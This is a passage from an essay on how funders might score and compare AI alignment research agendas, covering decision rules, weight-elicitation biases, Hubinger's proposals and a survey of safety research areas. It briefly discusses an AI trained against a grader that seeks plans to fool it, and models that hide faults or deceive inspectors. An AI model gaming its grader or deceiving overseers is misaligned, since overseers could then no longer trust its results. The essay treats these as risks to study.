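Some rules lie between the sum and the product. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes an analysis of a blood bank by the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, with two criteria: the risk of lacking a patient's blood type, and the amount of blood that expires unused. Blood bank professionals' preferences on one criterion depended on the level of the other, so he could not simply add the two. For outer alignment x and inner alignment y, both scored from 0 to 1, a simple rule of this kind would be

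V = w₁x + w₂y + kxy

If k is positive, better outer alignment is worth more when inner alignment is also good. If w₁ and w₂ are zero, only the product term remains. The drawback is that the panel has to estimate k as well as the weights, and the Department considers this kind of analysis too difficult for most non-specialists.

### Pass marks

A panel can instead set pass marks, reject the agendas that miss them, and rank the rest by a weighted sum. This suits a criterion with a natural threshold, but the choice of threshold can decide the winner. With equal weights and a pass mark of 3 on every criterion, A and B pass, and A wins. If the pass mark is raised to 4, only B passes. If it is 5 on the two alignment criteria and there is none on competitiveness, only C passes.

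All three choices sound reasonable, so a panel that has already seen the scores can pick its winner without meaning to. The Department warns of this bias and accepts pass marks that represent an independent standard, such as a safety threshold. It finds pass marks most useful for shortening a long list of options, and recommends full MCDA once the remaining options are hard to tell apart.

The usual pass-mark rule is conjunctive, so an option must pass on every named criterion. A disjunctive rule requires it to pass on at least one. The conjunctive rule suits complete proposals, while the disjunctive rule suits parts of proposals, which can be valuable for a single strength.

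A lexicographic rule restricts offsetting more than any pass mark does. It ranks the options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. If inner alignment comes first, C wins with its score of 8, and would still win if it scored 0 on competitiveness.

### Outranking

Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy and his colleagues began developing in France in the 1960s, compare options in pairs. In ELECTRE I, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it does at least as well together carry enough weight (concordance) and it does not trail too far behind on any single criterion. A large gap on one criterion therefore acts as a veto. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* emphasises that these methods can weigh reasons for and against a preference without putting all the criteria on a common scale.

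Suppose the three criteria have equal weight, an agenda needs two of them in its favour to outrank another, and a gap of more than 4 points triggers a veto. A beats B on outer alignment and competitiveness and trails by exactly 4 on inner alignment, so A outranks B. A also beats C on two criteria but trails by 5 on inner alignment, which triggers the veto. C beats B on both alignment criteria but trails by 5 on competitiveness, which also triggers it. This leaves A and C on a shortlist, with no order between them.

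| Rule, with equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.33 | 6.00 | 5.67 |
| Product | 192 | 196 | 112 |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pass mark of 5 on outer and inner alignment | fails | fails | passes |
| ELECTRE I, veto above 4 points | shortlisted | outranked | shortlisted |

The result depends on how large a gap the panel tolerates before the veto applies. If it tolerates a gap of 5, A outranks both other agendas. If it tolerates only 3, no agenda outranks any other.

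The veto also depends on how far an agenda falls behind its rivals rather than on what safety requires. If every agenda scored 2 for inner alignment, none would be vetoed on that criterion. In the version the Department describes, the method divides each gap between two agendas' scores by the largest gap on that criterion. A new applicant with an inner alignment score of 0 would raise the largest gap from 5 to 8, so A's shortfall against C would drop from 100 per cent of the largest gap to 63 per cent, and A could escape the veto.

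PROMETHEE, another outranking method, has no veto. As Bouyssou explains in *Outranking relations*, methods of this type give each pair a degree of preference, which can grow with the lead on each criterion. Suppose a lead of 5 points or more counts as 1, and smaller leads count in proportion. The preference for A over B is then (0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.33, and the preference for B over A is 0.8 / 3 = 0.27. If we subtract one from the other for every pair and add up the differences, we get the order A, B, C, as with the weighted sum. A again comes first despite its low inner alignment score.

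### Cycles among criteria

Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose B's competitiveness rises from 7 to 9. A beats C on outer alignment and competitiveness, C beats B on outer and inner alignment, and B now beats A on inner alignment and competitiveness. Each agenda loses to another on two of the three criteria, so there is no winner. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters.

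Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles in real data from a benchmark that compares language models on 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of measures, so cycles may still be uncommon in any single comparison.

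Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but brings back rank reversal. In world history, adding one model moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, and Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least two voters and three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions. If all voters prefer one option to another, the overall ranking must place that option higher. The order of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter may always get their way. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthen the theorem by showing that a rule that meets all the conditions except consistency can produce a cycle through every option.

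Criteria can be treated as voters. In *On some properties of outranking relations based on a concordance-discordance principle*, Bouyssou proves that if a method based on concordance alone always gives a consistent ranking, one criterion is a dictator, meaning that whenever it favours an option, so does the result. If the method only has to avoid cycles, one criterion can still block any preference that goes against it. The proofs assume that the options cover every combination of levels across the criteria, with at least three levels on each. A panel comparing three agendas may never meet a cycle, but a panel that keeps receiving new applications can't count on that.

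Vetoes do not solve the problem in general. Bouyssou shows in *Outranking relations* that ELECTRE I can produce any pattern of pairwise verdicts, including a cycle, given suitable scores, weights and vetoes.

One way to rule out cycles is to check whether the options can be arranged along a line so that each criterion's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top option. Gordienko and colleagues found this structure in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. With three options, the structure requires that one of them never comes last. A, B and C each come last once, so they lack it, although their original scores produce no cycle.

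The panel can instead use the size of the differences between agendas as well as their direction. A weighted sum on fixed scales does this, so Arrow's theorem, which covers methods that use only rankings, doesn't apply to it. The panel then has to define each scale so that equal steps on it are equally valuable, and decide how much gain on one criterion makes up for a given loss on another.

### Asking for probabilities

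For a complete proposal, the panel can avoid choosing a rule by asking for probabilities instead of scores:

P(success) = P(outer) × P(inner given outer) × P(adopted given both)

The first term is the chance of outer alignment, and the second is the chance of inner alignment if the objective is good. The third is the chance that developers adopt the system if it is aligned in both senses, which covers both kinds of competitiveness. These terms are also multiplied, but the multiplication follows from the rules of probability and does not depend on how anyone numbers a scale.

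If an expert gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 for the three terms, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21. The formula also gives a value to an agenda that supplies one part. A new inspection tool might raise the second term to 0.7 but make training expensive enough to lower the third to 0.5. The chance of success would still rise to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245, so the tool is worth having.

With the same numbers, competitiveness cannot make up for poor inner alignment. The chance that the system passes both alignment tests is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the chance that it fails at least one is 0.65. Suppose developers adopt 80 per cent of the systems that fail, because the faults are hidden and the systems skip costly checks. The chance that a misaligned system comes into use is then 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Raising the adoption rates for aligned and misaligned systems by 10 percentage points each would add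 3.5 points to the chance of success and 6.5 points to the chance that a misaligned system comes into use. A funder therefore needs both probabilities, because a dangerous system in wide use does far more damage than a safe one that goes unused.

The conditions in the formula also matter. The same expert, if asked how likely adoption is without those conditions, should say 0.21 + 0.52 = 0.73. Using that figure as the third term would give 0.26 instead of 0.21.

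Hubinger's proposals contain links of this kind. In one, developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult the model, and they regularly inspect it for deception. If training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass inspection, the method becomes too slow to compete. The model may also have to become stronger than the targets it learned from to be competitive, and then its overseer might no longer be stronger than it. An expert who estimates each term separately would miss both effects.

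### Compounding errors and other routes

Small errors compound when the terms are multiplied. If the three estimates (0.7, 0.5 and 0.6) are each 0.1 too high, the true chance of success is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12. If each is 0.1 too low, it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, nearly three times as high.

When three estimates are multiplied, errors in different directions partly cancel. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2. If all three are wrong by that factor in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. Someone who is generally optimistic or pessimistic is likely to err in the same direction on all three.

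Breaking a plan into more steps can also lower its estimated chance of success. An expert who never gives a step more than a 90 per cent chance can give a three-step plan at most a 73 per cent chance, and a ten-step plan at most 35 per cent. If the ten steps describe the same plan in more detail, the chance should not have changed. Estimates for later steps may also need to be higher, because they assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If researchers have found a good training objective, for example, they probably understand training better than they do now.

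Even a correct product gives the chance of success by only one route. A system with a flawed objective may still turn out safe because inspectors catch the problem, or developers may switch to another method. If some other route succeeds 20 per cent of the time when the original plan fails, the total chance of success is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37. A panel should therefore consider other routes before treating a low product as a low chance of a good outcome. For a grant decision, it also needs to know how much the grant would change the total chance of success.

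### The dispute over inner and outer alignment

The formula treats outer and inner alignment as separate steps. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) argues that this division makes alignment harder than it needs to be. He describes a common plan in which developers find an objective that very precisely captures what they want, train a model on it, and get the model to pursue only that objective.

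Turner's example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Developers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and train the AI to seek high grades. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the AI cares about grades rather than diamonds, so it looks for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95 per cent confident that such graders can be fooled in ways unrelated to what they are meant to measure, because a superintelligence would search an enormous range of plans. Success on inner alignment therefore raises the standard that outer alignment has to meet.

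Turner thinks developers do not need an objective that can withstand this. A loss function, the formula that scores a model during training, changes the model a little at a time. He compares it to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, although that is not the goal.

Turner also points out that the brain has circuits that reward some experiences, but people do not simply pursue those rewards. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising any reward signal. Turner argues that if human values arose without inner alignment in the only known case, researchers should not insist on it for AI.

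He acknowledges that this evidence is modest, and guesses that it amounts to about one bit against the inner and outer framework, enough to double the odds against it. He also accepts that developers control rewards much better than they control what a model learns, and that rewarding the final result works well in chess, where a win is easy to define. He offers no finished alternative, and his case against requiring every agenda to have a perfect objective is stronger than his case for any particular replacement.

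Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quotes, also limits the use of the terms. He applies them mainly to plans with two steps, finding a good objective and building a system that adopts it. He does not think one can generally look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner.

Hubinger later proposed a more general framework called "training stories". A training story has a training goal, which describes how the desired model should work internally, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce that model rather than another. In this framework, outer and inner alignment describe one type of story, in which the goal is a model that optimises its own training objective. Turner quotes Hubinger as saying that "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to assume that this is the right way to build an aligned model.

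*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, still discusses outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness under separate headings. This division is reasonable for a proposal that aims for a model that optimises its training objective, as long as the experts judge the objective against the strongest search for flaws in it that the model could make.

Other proposals need different questions. A method that works like the dog training would score low on outer alignment because its rewards do not describe the final goal. An unsuitable criterion like this can do more harm when the scoring rule allows less compensation. In a weighted sum, the low score would reduce the method's total. Under a product, a minimum or a pass mark, it could eliminate the method, even if training would have produced exactly the model the developers wanted.

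The panel can avoid this by taking its first two questions from the training story. The first is how likely it is that we would want the model the developers are aiming for. The second is how likely training is to produce that model, assuming we would want it. The chance of adoption stays as the third term. For the dog-training method, the experts would then judge the behaviour it aims to produce and the evidence that its rewards produce that behaviour, without needing to ask whether those rewards would be safe to maximise.

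## Experiments on how people assign weights

A funder who adds up weighted scores has to get the weights from somebody, usually a panel. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people can supply the kind of weights this additive model needs. They typically change something that should alter the weights, such as the range of a criterion, or something that should not, such as how the criteria are listed, and see whether people's weights change. Most participants have been students making hypothetical choices.

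### Changing the range

If the gap between the best and worst options on a criterion widens, the criterion's weight should rise in proportion. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied this range and found that people adjusted their weights too little, a failure called range insensitivity. The paper's index of adjustment is 1 if people change their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't change them. Monat reports that it ran from 0.17 to 0.75 in the experiment, with a mean of 0.34.

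The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Asking directly how important each criterion was gave an index of only 0.12. Swing weighting, where the question includes each criterion's worst and best levels, gave 0.62, and trade-off weighting gave 0.63 to 0.78. In trade-off weighting, the analyst looks for changes on two criteria that exactly offset each other. For example, a panel might say that raising inner alignment from 3 to 5 would just make up for letting competitiveness fall from 8 to 2. Two-fifths of the swing on inner alignment is then worth the whole swing on competitiveness, so competitiveness gets two-fifths of inner alignment's weight.

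Most of the other experiments in Monat's review found little or no adjustment. In one series by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, people ignored the range in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew. People may therefore rely on a general opinion about importance when they have one, and look at the range only when they don't. Alignment researchers usually have strong opinions about inner alignment before they see any applicants, so they may ignore the range too.

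In the earlier example, B overtook A when agenda D doubled the range of outer alignment and the weights stayed equal. A would have stayed ahead if the panel had raised that criterion's weight by at least 27 per cent of the required increase, but Fischer's result for direct questions suggests that a panel asked about importance would raise it by less than that.

In *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, Morton and Fasolo (2009) conclude that no method is perfect, but that swing and trade-off questions are better than direct questions about importance. They are baffled that people can answer direct questions at all, and they refuse to answer them themselves.

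### Splitting a criterion

People tend to give an objective more total weight when it is split into parts, which is known as the splitting bias. If competitiveness deserves a weight of 0.2, training and performance competitiveness should share that 0.2 when a panel lists them separately, but their combined weight would probably be higher. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, described by three, four, five or six criteria. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers calculated the weights from people's overall judgments of the options.

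Later experiments found the same effect. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, found five studies devoted to the splitting bias, all of which reported it. Warning people does not reliably prevent the bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, worked with local residents and students on a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. The bias appeared even among participants told to avoid it. Some students treated the task as an exercise in arithmetic.

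Most of this evidence is group averages, which can hide what individuals do. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that dividing a criterion lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, attributes this to people choosing numbers mostly to rank the criteria, while the analyst treats the gaps between the numbers as meaningful. Suppose a panelist gives 100 points to inner alignment, 90 to outer alignment and 80 to competitiveness. Competitiveness gets 80 of the 270 points, or 30 per cent. If she instead rates its two parts separately and continues down in tens, they get 80 and 70 of 340 points, or 44 per cent together.

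### Asking the same people in different ways

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports an internet experiment in which each participant chose their own criteria and weighted them by five methods, including direct rating, swing and trade-off weighting. Pöyhönen attributes the differences between methods largely to their starting numbers. In SMART, a rating method, people give 10 points to the least important criterion and work upwards, while in swing weighting they give 100 to the most important swing and work downwards. In her example, the same person might give four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points with SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. The top criterion then has half of the total weight with SMART and 29 per cent with swing weighting.

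Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found a difference in this direction when students weighted criteria for choosing a means of transport. The students gave more weight to the most important criteria, and less to the least important, with SMART than with swing weighting. Other comparisons are less consistent. According to Marttunen and colleagues, Fischer's participants gave the most important criterion more weight with the trade-off method than with swing weighting or direct rating, while Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no difference among these three methods in the later published version of their study.

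The weights people assign through trade-offs also depend on which criterion serves as the reference. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people made trade-offs among three features of an apartment. Participants' weights differed significantly depending on whether every trade-off involved the most important feature or the least important one. Using both as references reduced the bias.

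These comparisons show that at least some of the weights are wrong, but rarely which ones, because nobody knows a person's true weights. Rezaei had earlier devised a task for which he could calculate the correct weights. People using either SMART or swing weighting gave too much weight to minor criteria and too little to major ones. However, they were estimating from a graphical display, so some of their errors may have come from misreading it.

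### Weights in real decisions

Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same biases in 61 real applications of MCDA to environmental and energy decisions, which produced 230 sets of weights. Most analysts used hierarchical weighting, in which people divide the weight among a few main objectives, then divide each objective's share among its sub-criteria.

The shape of the hierarchy appeared to affect the weights. The researchers compared the largest and smallest branches in 103 sets of weights from 23 applications. In 71 per cent of the sets, the average sub-criterion in the smallest branch had more weight than the average one in the largest, a pattern they call the asymmetry bias. It works against a finely divided objective, because people set the objective's total weight without much regard to how many parts must share it. Some of the differences may have been deliberate, since a branch with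 two sub-criteria can deserve as much weight as one with eight. In 20 sets, the most heavily weighted sub-criterion did not belong to the most heavily weighted branch. It belonged to the smallest branch in 17 of them, which is more suggestive of a bias.

The researchers found no evidence of the equalising bias, a tendency to give all criteria similar weights. Among 96 sets of weights for two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. Only 5 per cent of the sets had nearly equal weights. By contrast, *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) tested five methods on 146 students choosing a mode of public transport. It found more of this bias with SMART, swing weighting and dividing up a fixed number of points than with AHP.

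Students and stakeholders might differ partly because a student with no interest in the decision may have no clear preferences, which makes equal weights an easy answer. In many of the real cases, people cared about the outcome, discussed their weights with an analyst, and sometimes revised them. The procedures also differed, since most laboratory evidence for the splitting bias comes from weighting all the criteria at once, and only one of the 61 applications clearly did this. Rezaei and colleagues found that hierarchical weighting reduced the equalising bias with all five methods.

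The field result shows that people do not give equal weights, but their weights could still be biased toward equality. Somebody whose real weights ran from 0.05 to 0.7 might report a range from 0.15 to 0.43, and the published cases would not reveal the difference. In about a third of the sets used to test for asymmetry, the largest and smallest branches had roughly equal total weights, which is what such a bias would produce. The sample was also not random, and one application could contribute as many as 25 sets of weights, so a single analyst's habits could influence the results.

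Range insensitivity has also had serious effects in real cases. In a wind farm study that Marttunen and colleagues describe, one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. Across the applications that included both, environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. The researchers suggest that this is because many participants represented environmental interests and few would have had to pay. Some people also object on principle to trading nature for money. A panel of alignment researchers might undervalue competitiveness for similar reasons, since the developers would pay the extra cost of training.

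### Competitiveness as one criterion or two

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) models these effects by assuming that people start with equal weights within each group of criteria and then adjust too little. A panel can use this model to estimate how its weights would change if it split competitiveness into several criteria but kept inner alignment as one.

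Suppose the panel's real weights are the earlier swing weights of 0.3 for outer alignment, 0.5 for inner alignment and 0.2 for competitiveness, and that its stated weights are halfway between these and equal weights. With three criteria, competitiveness gets (0.2 + 0.333) / 2 = 0.267. If competitiveness is split into training and performance competitiveness, each with a real weight of 0.1, each gets (0.1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175, so together they get 0.35. The weight on inner alignment falls from 0.417 to 0.375. The table shows the effect on the three agendas, assuming that each agenda scores the same on both kinds of competitiveness.

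| How the panel sets the weights | Outer | Inner | Competitiveness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 72.5 |
| Three criteria together | 0.317 | 0.417 | 0.267 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 65.4 |
| Four criteria together | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.350 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| Alignment against competitiveness, then within each | 0.284 | 0.366 | 0.350 | 63.4 | 58.4 | 57.9 |

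Splitting competitiveness moves C from first place to last. Even a weaker pull towards equality can change the winner. With four criteria, A overtakes C once the stated weights move about 42 per cent of the way to equality, compared with about 73 per cent with three criteria.

The last row shows that hierarchical weighting alone does not solve the problem. If the panel first weighs alignment as a whole against competitiveness, the pull toward equal weights acts on only two objectives, and competitiveness again gets 0.35. If the panel first weighs outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness, and divides competitiveness afterwards, its total weight stays at 0.267 and C still ranks first.

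### Equal weights as a benchmark

If people's weights are this unreliable, a panel might consider giving every criterion the same weight. The best-known argument for this is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979). In one of his examples, judges predicted the first-year grades of psychology graduate students from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the same ten variables with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, while weights fitted by regression gave 0.57 when applied to new cases.

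Equal weights did well partly because accidental patterns in a small sample cannot affect them. Someone still had to choose relevant variables, put them on comparable scales and know whether a high value of each was a good sign.

Dawes's result concerns predicting a measurable outcome, such as grades. Once the grades are known, they show which weights predicted best. A funder's weights on safety and cost express what she wants, so no later measurement can show that equal weights were right. His result would apply more directly if she used ratings of a team and its plan to predict whether a project will meet its milestones.

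Equal weights are still a useful benchmark. If they lead to the same agenda as the panel's own weights, the panel has little reason to keep arguing about weights. In the example, equal weights on the three stretched scales favour A and the swing weights favour C, so the panel should be able to explain why inner alignment deserves more than a third of the weight. The benchmark depends on the list of criteria and their scales, so the panel has to settle both beforehand.

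### Using only the order

A panel that can rank the swings but not put numbers on them can use surrogate weights, which a formula derives from the ranking. Rank-order centroid weights, a common choice, are the average of all the sets of weights consistent with the ranking. For three criteria, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which is also the average of the three extreme sets used earlier to compare the agendas. With inner alignment ranked first, outer alignment second and competitiveness third, C scores 81.9, B 58.1 and A 38.9.

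Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron's *SMARTS and SMARTER* (1994) reported that this method performs about 98 per cent as well as full swing weighting, without asking people for difficult judgments. It suits people who use numbers mainly to express an order, as Pöyhönen thinks most do. But it assumes that the ranking is right and that the gaps between weights are typical for that ranking.

Surrogate weights do not prevent the splitting bias. Pöyhönen points out that they can create it even when the person's judgments are consistent. If the panel splits competitiveness into two parts without changing its views, and ranks them third and fourth, the formula gives them weights of 0.15 and 0.06. Their total of 0.21 is nearly double the 0.11 that competitiveness had as one criterion.

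### Using more than one method

Pöyhönen recommends combining methods and letting people revise their answers when the results conflict. There is little direct evidence that this helps. When she and Hämäläinen repeated the original experiments on splitting and ranges with people who had learned how the methods work, the biases shrank. However, the groups were small, and she calls the findings very preliminary.

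There is somewhat more evidence for asking for weights from opposite ends. Besides the trade-off experiment by Sun and colleagues, Rezaei and colleagues tested the best-worst method, in which people compare every criterion with both the most and the least important one. It gave less weight to minor criteria and more to major ones than SMART or swing weighting did. Rezaei invented the method, and more uneven weights are not necessarily more accurate. Still, the result is what one would expect if SMART and swing weighting pull weights towards equality.

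For the three agendas, a panel could set swing weights and then check them with a few trade-off questions, including one between inner alignment and each kind of competitiveness. If the two methods give inner alignment weights of 0.5 and 0.42, and the other two weights stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, C ranks first either way. If they give 0.5 and 0.3, a different agenda ranks first under each method, and the panel should revisit the trade-off on which its answers conflict.

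## Surveys and written comparisons of alignment research

Agendas A, B and C and their ratings are hypothetical. Several groups have compared real alignment research, some in prose and some by asking experts for numbers. A funder who wants to use the results needs to know exactly what the organisers asked and who answered.

### Eleven proposals in prose

In May 2020, Hubinger judged his eleven proposals on the four criteria and gave his reasons in prose, without scoring or ranking the proposals. He noted in a footnote that he chose their order purely for teaching. He warned that each entry was his own version of an approach, which its inventors might not endorse. The comparison is dated (its example of a successful predictive model is GPT-2), but the way he reasoned is still useful.

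STEM AI is a scheme that trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger thought it probably fails on outer alignment, because a model that solved such problems as well as possible would be likely to develop aims, such as gaining resources, that conflict with people's. But he thought the system might still be aligned overall if inner alignment techniques prevented this in practice, which could be easier if the model knows nothing about humans.

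He found a gap in inner alignment, because even a model limited to science could build another model without that limit. He thought developers could close the gap either by preventing the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or by making sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences.

He left training competitiveness open because it depended on how hard science would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Performance competitiveness depended on what people wanted AI for. STEM AI might be worth more than any other form of advanced AI if they wanted cures for major illnesses, but it would do badly if they wanted their first advanced AI to help align the second. It might also do harm, because its inventions could make other advanced AI easier to build without making it easier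 to align.

If a panel replaced Hubinger's written assessment with four scores, including a 2 out of 10 for outer alignment, readers couldn't tell from the scores that success on inner alignment could make up for the weakness. A pass mark on outer alignment would then eliminate a scheme that Hubinger thought might be safe. Similarly, a 5 for performance competitiveness could mean that the scheme is mediocre at everything, or that it is superb for one purpose and useless for another. The written assessment keeps these qualifications and shows researchers what they would have to find out to change the verdict.

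Prose is much worse at showing how large a difference is. For example, Hubinger thought that training a model to win human approval might produce a more useful system than training it to imitate humans, because people can recognise good ideas they could not have produced. He also thought outer alignment would be harder to guarantee with approval training. Two funders could agree with both claims and still choose different schemes. The comparison is also one person's judgment, and readers can't tell how many other researchers would share it.

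### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues instead asked many researchers for numbers. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 (about 10 per cent) took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they did not know well. They produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

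Respondents rated two statements about each area on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and "implementing the resulting solutions" would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, and ranked the other 76. The table gives the top five and some lower-ranked areas, with the number of answers in brackets.

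| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for abilities related to weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
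| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 63 | Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) | 10.07 |

The top area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. The other four involve testing models for dangerous abilities or watching what they do.

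Hubinger had compared three of the lower-ranked areas in 2020. In debate, models criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, people use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into easier parts. Recursive reward modelling also breaks tasks down, until people can judge which results deserve a reward.

Some areas ranked low even though respondents thought them important. Eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned even when nobody can check them, scored 4.25 for importance, and iterated amplification scored 4.00. Lower tractability scores pulled both down the ranking, and O'Brien and colleagues list them among areas that may need more time and money. Access control, which protects a model's internal parameters from theft, ties for third place on importance alone but comes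 44th on promise. A funder with $100 million and ten years should probably start with the importance scores.

The advice to funders does not always follow from the ranking. For grants below $10 million, O'Brien and colleagues recommend "scalable oversight tools" among other things, but no area in their scalable oversight category ranks above 32nd. They may have meant monitoring agents, which ranks fourth but belongs to a different category.

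### How much a few answers matter

The first-place ranking is based on three importance ratings, all 5, and four tractability ratings. If one of the three people who rated importance had agreed instead of strongly agreeing, the average importance would have been 4.67 and the promise score 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, which is third place. If that person had been neutral, the score would have been 18.42, which is sixth.

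Promise scores are more stable for areas that more people rated. Sixteen people rated "detecting and addressing previously unmeasured or latent capabilities", which ranks sixth. If one of them had rated its importance one step lower, its promise score would have fallen by 0.27. The same change would have lowered the first-place area's score by 1.42. But more than a third of the ranked areas have only three or four importance ratings.

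The answers also come in blocks because respondents chose whole categories to rate. Evaluations of weapons, deception and cyber abilities take three of the top five places, but they all belong to one category and none has more than four ratings, so their places probably depend on the same three or four people. A fourth area in that category, testing whether AI can automate AI research, had too few ratings to be ranked, as did every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. These areas are missing because of who answered, so their absence isn't evidence of what the field thinks of them.

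The promise score is a product, so it also depends on how the scale is numbered. If the answers are numbered from 0 to 4, "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" scores 4 × 2.5 = 10 and falls from 12th place to 14th, while access control falls from 44th to 48th. These changes are modest, and a single changed answer affects the top places more than renumbering does.

The list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains an error. O'Brien and colleagues say that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both statements, but the published list is the top 15 by promise. It includes mechanistic understanding and safety in interactions between several AI agents, which average only 3.50 and 3.86 on tractability. It leaves out communication protocols between agents and pluralistic value alignment, which meet the standard.

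Averages can also hide disagreement. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" includes earlier work by Bengio, the founder of LawZero, on AI systems with safety guarantees. It ranks 45th, with an average tractability of 3.33 from 12 people. The variance was 2.97, the highest for tractability in the published list of disagreements. That is a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a scale with only four steps, so many answers must have been near the two ends rather than close to the average. A funder considering LawZero would learn more from asking these 12 people why they disagree than from the rank.

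O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had hoped for more than the 53 responses they received, and ask readers to treat the survey as "one piece of evidence among many, rather than as ground truth". They also note that the field changed after the survey closed, for instance with new reasoning models.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order. Among the nineteen areas with at least nine importance ratings, the top three are monitoring agents, detecting hidden capabilities, and evaluation methods. The bottom three are control theory, the theory of causal incentives, and training models on feedback from other AI systems. Evaluation therefore still ranks above theory when areas with fewer ratings are excluded. The survey does not show whether this is because evaluation is the better investment or because the questions and respondents favoured it.

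### What the questions reward

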